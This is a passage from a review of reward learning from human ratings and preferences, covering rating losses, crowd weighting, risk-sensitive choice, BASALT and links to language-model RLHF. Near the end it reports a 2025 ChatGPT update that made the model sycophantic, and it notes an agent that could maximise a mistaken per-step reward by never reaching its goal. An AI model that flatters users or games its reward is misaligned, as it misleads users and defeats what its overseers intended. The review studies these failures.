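The case for ratings seems to conflict only partly with the earlier exoskeleton papers, which favoured comparisons because people give them more reliably than numerical scores. Li and colleagues contrast numerical scores with both comparisons and ordinal labels, and the ratings in the 2024 paper are ordinal labels. To support the reliability of comparisons, Li and colleagues cite a 2005 paper on how people click on search results, which is a different task from judging robots.

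Researchers still disagree about whether ratings or pairwise preferences contain more error. The ROIAL team expected ratings to be noisier because a person's standard can shift over a session. White and colleagues point out that people struggle to compare similar clips, which takes longer and may produce mistakes. Both could be right, since a comparison does not require a stable standard but is hard when the options are close. Two similar clips are easy to rate if both are clearly bad, but the ratings then do not show which is better.

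Neither team measured consistency directly, for example by having people judge the same behaviour again later in the session, and both leave this to future work. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings to find generally good behaviour and then using comparisons to refine it.

### Changes to the rating loss

Several later papers modify the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. Rose and colleagues replaced the product in the class-probability formula with the squared distance between the return and the middle of the class. Multiplying out the terms shows that the two formulas differ only in that the old one gives wider classes more weight, by a factor of exp(kw²/4) for a class of width w. If all classes are equally wide, the formulas are identical.

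This factor cannot exceed 1.03 when k = 0.1. Yet Rose and colleagues report an average return of 228 with the old formula and 615 with the new one in Quadruped with six classes. The change in formula can hardly explain such a large gap, so variation between runs is a more likely cause. They used simulated ratings and describe the paper as work in progress. They advise keeping k near 1.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) raises a different objection, that the loss treats the classes as unordered, although a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. The paper therefore also trains the reward model by regression, which treats ratings as numbers. The objection is only partly right, because the loss already orders the classes by return. With five equal classes numbered 0 to 4 and k = 30, the penalty for a clip rated 3 is 1.5 if its estimated return is in the middle of class 4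 and 5.3 if it is in the middle of class 1.

Wu and colleagues kept the loss but also used the ratings to push the system away from behaviour that resembles poorly rated clips, most strongly for the lowest class. Average returns improved in 22 of 24 combinations of task and number of classes. The exceptions were Quadruped and a finger-spinning task, both with three classes. The largest gain, 226% in Quadruped with five classes, is doubtful. The return used to calculate it, 742.05 ± 50.99, is identical to the one for Walker with four classes, which suggests a copying error.

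Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor made the most thorough change in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026). They object that the 2024 loss pulls all clips in a class towards the middle of its range, even if the rater sees large differences between them. This is roughly true of the inner classes, but in the top and bottom classes the loss pulls returns towards 1 and 0 respectively, which also squeezes the clips together.

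Kharyal and colleagues' method, R4, takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by estimated return and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. R4 needs no class boundaries. They prove that, if the ratings contain no errors and the model can represent the rater's reward function, the best solutions are exactly those that rank every higher-rated clip above every lower-rated one.

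R4 thus turns ratings into comparisons. If a rater labels 50 clips good and 50 bad, those 100 ratings imply 2,500 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, and many will be wrong if the rater's standard shifts halfway through.

In simulations, R4 did better than three methods that learn from comparisons. For each task, the table shows the average final return over five runs for R4 and for the best of the other three methods.

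| Task | Best comparison method | 2024 rating method | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 627 | 77 | 737 |
| Walker, standing | 293 | 239 | 594 |
| Cheetah, running | 502 | 111 | 748 |
| Quadruped, walking | 142 | 438 | 501 |
| Quadruped, running | 215 | 467 | 451 |
| Humanoid, standing | 30 | 5 | 537 |

The 2024 method beat the best comparison method only in the two Quadruped tasks. Against PEBBLE alone, it won three tasks and lost three. Ratings are therefore not better than preferences under every learning method. R4's lead may also come from choosing clips differently or collecting more feedback early on. In the Walker walking task, the simulated rater began with 16 classes and made no errors, so each answer could provide up to 4 bits of information.

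Kharyal and colleagues also had eight people rate clips, seven for a simulated reaching arm and six for Hopper. They chose their own scales and used between 4 and 12 classes. With 100 ratings per person, R4 reached an average return of 1,410 in Hopper, compared with 724 for the 2024 method, and it also did better with the arm. Nobody in this study gave pairwise preferences, so the results support the new loss over the old one but don't show whether ratings work better than comparisons.

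## Mistaken answers, disagreement between people, and the specification of what humans want

A system that learns from people's judgements usually assumes that they all reflect a single reward function. Answers can fail to fit that assumption for three reasons. People make random mistakes, which average out over enough answers. People may also want different things, in which case averaging their answers produces a compromise that perhaps nobody wanted. The formula linking rewards to answers may also be wrong, and then more answers only make the system more confident in a wrong estimate.

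A single odd answer looks the same in all three cases. The noisy labels in the ROIAL trial, for example, could come from mistakes or from a standard that shifted during the session. A system needs many answers and some record of who gave them to tell the causes apart.

### Weighting the members of a crowd

In Crowd-PrefRL, Chhan and colleagues have every member of a crowd answer the same queries, then combine the answers into one label per query. Crowd-PrefRL estimates each person's reliability from how the crowd's answers agree, without knowing any correct answers, rather than giving everyone equal influence as a majority vote would. The technique comes from a 2014 paper by Parisi and colleagues on combining predictions from several sources.

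Suppose Ana picks the better behaviour 95% of the time, Ben and Carl each pick it 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. Ana then agrees with each of them on 63.5% of queries, but Ben and Carl agree with each other on only 54.5%. This pattern suggests that Ana is the most reliable of the three.

To use it, the method codes each answer as +1 for behaviour A or −1 for behaviour B and calculates the covariance of each pair of people, a measure of how far their answers vary together. The *leading eigenvector* of the resulting matrix provides one weight per person, and these weights capture the strongest shared pattern in the answers. In the ideal case, a person's weight is proportional to how far their accuracy exceeds 50%, which here gives weights of about 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The combined label is

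label = sign(v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + v_M f_M)

where f is a person's answer, v is that person's weight and M is the size of the crowd. If Ana prefers A while Ben and Carl prefer B, the sum is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3. This is positive, so the label is A, although a majority vote would have chosen B. Over many queries, the majority vote would be right about 85% of the time and the weighted label 95%.

The weights only approximate the statistically best ones. If four people like Ben all disagreed with Ana, they would outvote her by 1.2 to 0.9, though she would be right in about 61% of such cases.

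Chhan and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, most of whom made errors on 15% to 40% of queries. An earlier study had found error rates of 12% to 37% in real people. For the Walker task, Chhan and colleagues drew random crowds of 7, 11 and 15 users, 100 of each size. The weighted labels contained fewer errors than the majority vote in about 90% of crowds, mostly by 0 to 4 percentage points, and fewer errors than the best individual member's labels in nearly all crowds. The advantage was larger when members differed more in reliability.

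The team then trained simulated robots using labels from two crowds of 15. They chose one crowd because weighting reduced its label errors by about 4 points, and the other because weighting made little difference. With the first crowd, robots trained on weighted labels behaved better than those trained on majority votes in Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah, and almost as well as those trained on error-free labels in Walker and Quadruped. The second crowd showed a similar but weaker trend. Chhan and colleagues think small improvements compound, because a better reward estimate early in training leads to better behaviour in later rounds.

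That is plausible, but the first crowd came from the favourable end of the range. The team also left the two best and two worst of 10 runs out of each training curve and averaged the other 6, which makes the results look steadier than they were.

A budget of 1,000 queries also requires 15,000 answers from a crowd of 15, because each person answers every query. The same people could instead have given one answer to each of 15,000 different queries, and fitting a reward model to those answers would also average out some of the noise. The experiments only compare ways of combining repeated answers, so they don't test whether repeating queries is better than asking new ones.

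No real people took part. The method requires everyone to answer every query and assumes that their errors are independent. If a camera angle hides a robot's stumble from the whole crowd, everyone may make the same mistake, and the method will treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

### Finding a minority with a different goal

Crowd-PrefRL also assumes that most of the crowd shares one goal. The method needs some assumption like this to determine which side is right, because reversing the sign of every weight fits the covariances equally well.

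To see whether the weights could reveal a minority, Chhan and colleagues simulated a one-legged robot that can run forwards or jump high. Of 150 users, 110 judged its behaviour by forward speed and 40 by height. The robot had trained on the average of the two rewards. After 25,000 training steps, the users' weights formed two clusters, and a standard statistical criterion identified two groups without the number being set in advance. When the team combined the answers within each inferred group, about 1% of the resulting labels were wrong for the minority and none were wrong for the majority.

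In a smaller crowd, with 11 users in the majority and 4 in the minority, the dividing line between the groups' weights lay near zero. A negative weight reverses a vote, so if a minority member with a negative weight prefers the higher jump, the formula counts that as a vote against it. This works well against saboteurs, whom Parisi and colleagues had in mind, but it can also reverse the votes of honest people who want something else. A system should therefore look for groups before it combines the answers.

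After 100,000 steps, the clusters had disappeared. The robot now tended to jump higher in its faster runs, so both groups preferred the same runs. Chhan and colleagues conclude that the robot had learned to satisfy everyone. The result shows only that the groups ranked these runs alike, and each group might still have preferred a robot trained only for its own goal. The users' goals had not changed, so they could disagree again if the robot's behaviour changed.

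Chhan and colleagues leave open what a system should do once it has found two groups, but one of their suggestions is to let people assign a weight to each reward function. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), on which Novoseller is the fourth of six authors, studies a similar arrangement in a simulated city that divides limited resources among competing demands. A user might weight economic growth at 0.7 and reducing congestion at 0.3, and a single policy should adapt to any such weights without retraining. Jiang and colleagues call these weights "preferences", although nobody compares two behaviours.

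The benchmark has 19 problems, the largest with 100 kinds of demand. Researchers usually score such policies by *hypervolume*, which is high when a policy's solutions cover a wide range of good trade-offs. A high hypervolume does not guarantee that a user who asks for more growth gets it. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an *ordering score*, the rank correlation between an objective's weight and its result, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

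A network can do well on one of the two measures and poorly on the other. On one of the largest problems, a network designed for graphs reached a hypervolume of 33.7 million, compared with 7.9 million for a simpler network, but its ordering score was 0.54 against 0.82. If the rescaling is linear, a score of 0.5 means no relation, so the graph network's results were almost unrelated to the user's weights. The experiments used automatically generated weights, so they do not show whether people can express what they want through weights. Someone also has to write a formula for each objective, so part of the original difficulty of specifying what humans want remains.

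People could steer a system while it plans, as the papers on military command propose, instead of setting weights in advance. Madison and colleagues treat how to divide roles between people and AI on a team as a separate research problem.

### When people do not choose by the formula

The usual models of choice also assume that people weigh uncertain outcomes by their probabilities, but behavioural economists have long found that people give too much weight to rare disasters and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a simulated robot that moves among pedestrians to study how these tendencies affect reward learning.

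They modelled risk-sensitive users with *cumulative prospect theory*, developed by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one version, a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and people distort a probability p according to

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

With γ = 0.61, a person treats a 1% chance as if it were about 8%. Suppose this person rejects a fast route because of a small risk of collision. A system that assumes the person doesn't distort probabilities can explain the choice only by overestimating how bad the person considers a collision.

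Tung and colleagues trained one learner that assumed expected utility and another that estimated the distortions together with the rewards. They tested both on simulated users only. As expected, each learner did better when its assumptions matched the users: the second chose considerably better actions when users were risk-sensitive, and the first did better when they were not. The study also shows that a mismatch can lead to considerably worse actions and that more data may not fix this. With risk-sensitive users, the first learner's regret remained higher than the second's as comparisons accumulated.

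Even a correct model of how a person judges risk does not settle whether the robot should combine the person's values with the true probabilities or keep the person's exaggerated caution. The person might well want the robot to keep that caution near pedestrians.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) more directly tested the assumption that people add up the rewards in each clip. They compared it with the regret model, which assumes that people judge the quality of the decisions. Regret here means how far the decisions in one clip fall short of the best available, rather than losses over a whole learning process.

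Their participants judged a delivery vehicle that loses a point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose the goal is ten moves away. In one clip, the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and collects three coins, for a total of 0. In another, it makes three moves straight towards the goal, for a total of −3. A person who adds up the rewards would prefer the first clip. But after that clip the vehicle is 13 moves from the goal and can finish with at most 37 points, while after the second it is seven moves away and can finish with 40, so a person who looks at the decisions would prefer the second.

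Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring people's answers closer to each formula instead of looking for a better formula. They displayed the relevant number beside each clip, trained people to calculate it, or changed the wording of the question. The table compares each intervention with a control group. The last column is based on the team's reading of performance curves, not a statistical test.

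| Intervention | Target model | People in intervention group | Did answers move closer to the model? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Sum of rewards | 39 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Show the number | Quality of decisions | 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Train people | Sum of rewards | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, it got worse |
| Train people | Quality of decisions | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
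| Train people, then switch to a new task | Sum of rewards | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new task | Quality of decisions | 10 | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Sum of rewards | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Change the question | Quality of decisions | 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Showing the number requires knowing the true reward, so it can only serve as a proof of concept. Changing the question is much easier. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the task with random teleportation, none of the new wordings significantly moved answers in the intended direction, and one meant to favour a third model significantly moved them towards the decision model.

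The control groups provide some of the strongest evidence against the usual assumption. In the experiment with a new task, untrained people's answers fit the decision model better than trained people's answers fit the sum. Dueling Posterior Sampling and Crowd-PrefRL rely on the sum, but CoSpar does not.

A better fit also does not guarantee a better reward function, as the third row of the table shows. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute that failure to ambiguities in what the sum model can identify. A likely example is the extra reward per step, which cannot be detected by comparing equally long clips. It is harmless when every run has the same length, but the delivery task ends when the vehicle reaches its goal, so a system that mistakenly adds enough reward per step would earn the most reward by never arriving.

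Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. This distinction was clear in the experiments because participants learned the scoring rules beforehand. It would be harder to maintain when people judge whether a walk is comfortable or a driver is considerate, where a question about immediate outcomes may leave out part of what they care about. The team gives the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket may still be a poor decision. They suggest asking people about both the outcome and the decision, which seems wiser than training everyone to ignore one of them.

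### Minecraft tasks without a written reward

The four tasks in the 2022 BASALT competition were to find a cave, build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build an animal pen without harming the village, and build a house in the village's style. Teams could use recordings of people playing, plus up to ten hours of human feedback per final training run. Milani and colleagues then collected 3,049 valid answers from 65 online workers who compared videos of the results.

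Novoseller's team, KAIROS, combined imitation of the recordings with a reward model fitted to pairwise preferences. Its entry won a research award but averaged −0.36, slightly below the −0.32 of the organisers' baseline, which only imitated people. Two human players scored 2.17 and 2.43, and a program that acted at random scored −1.35. The winning team scored 0.73 by combining learned components with hand-written instructions for parts of each task.

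Another prize-winning team that aimed to learn a reward from preferences scored −0.38. Preference learning had no visible advantage over imitation in this competition, but the teams had only a few months and a limited computing budget, so these results are weak evidence about preference learning in general. The judges also had trouble telling the programs apart, and declared a draw in 28% of comparisons for the cave and 44% for the animal pen.

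*DIP-RL* grew out of this entry and removes the human judge. Its experiments used 25 recordings of people chopping trees and a rule that always ranks a clip from a recording above a clip of the learning system. Early in training, the rule is nearly always right and spares people from comparing one bad clip with another. But if the system becomes as good as the people it learns from, the rule still ranks its clips lower. This error is systematic, so more comparisons of the same kind would not remove it.

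Novoseller and her colleagues hid the number of logs from DIP-RL. On average over training, it still collected about 2.5 times as many logs as ordinary reinforcement learning that received a point per log. SQIL, a simpler imitation method that gives a reward of 1 for every recorded step and 0 for every step the learner takes, collected 13.8% more than DIP-RL. Each method was trained only once, so it is hard to tell how much of either difference was luck.

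### The comparison with language models

RLHF for language models commonly starts in the same way as Novoseller's work. People compare two responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices with the logistic formula. Developers still collect such data. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, hired workers help improve its models through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists preference data for reinforcement learning.

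An exoskeleton wearer gives about 20 or 30 comparisons, all about their own comfort, and the system serves only that person. A language model, by contrast, learns from many annotators and then serves people who had no part in its training. Chhan and colleagues point out that developers usually treat these annotators as a single person. Crowd-PrefRL needs several people's answers to the same query and a record of who gave each one, which public datasets typically lack, partly because of cost. Without this data, the answers of a minority with a different goal look like noise.

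The unit of judgement also differs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models treats a response as a single decision, so adding up rewards and judging decisions largely amount to the same thing. The distinction matters when a model takes a long series of actions and a person compares complete records of them. Credit assignment, which is central to Dueling Posterior Sampling, then becomes a problem for language models too.

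Developers also specify goals in writing. Anthropic trains its models towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution. For Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, Anthropic (2026) lists user feedback and synthetic data from other models among the training data. In a variant called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, a language model makes the comparisons, often by applying written principles. This costs less than paying human judges and avoids fatigue, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Fifteen such judges would violate Crowd-PrefRL's assumption of independent errors, and the method would give them high weights because they agree.

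Many people's answers can also share an error. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* examines an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT too eager to please its users. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, which are in effect ratings with two classes. Willison (2025) highlights the company's view that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". OpenAI considers the thumbs data often useful and names several changes that may have contributed. But if many users approve of flattery, their ratings will agree, and neither a majority vote nor weights based on agreement would correct the error.
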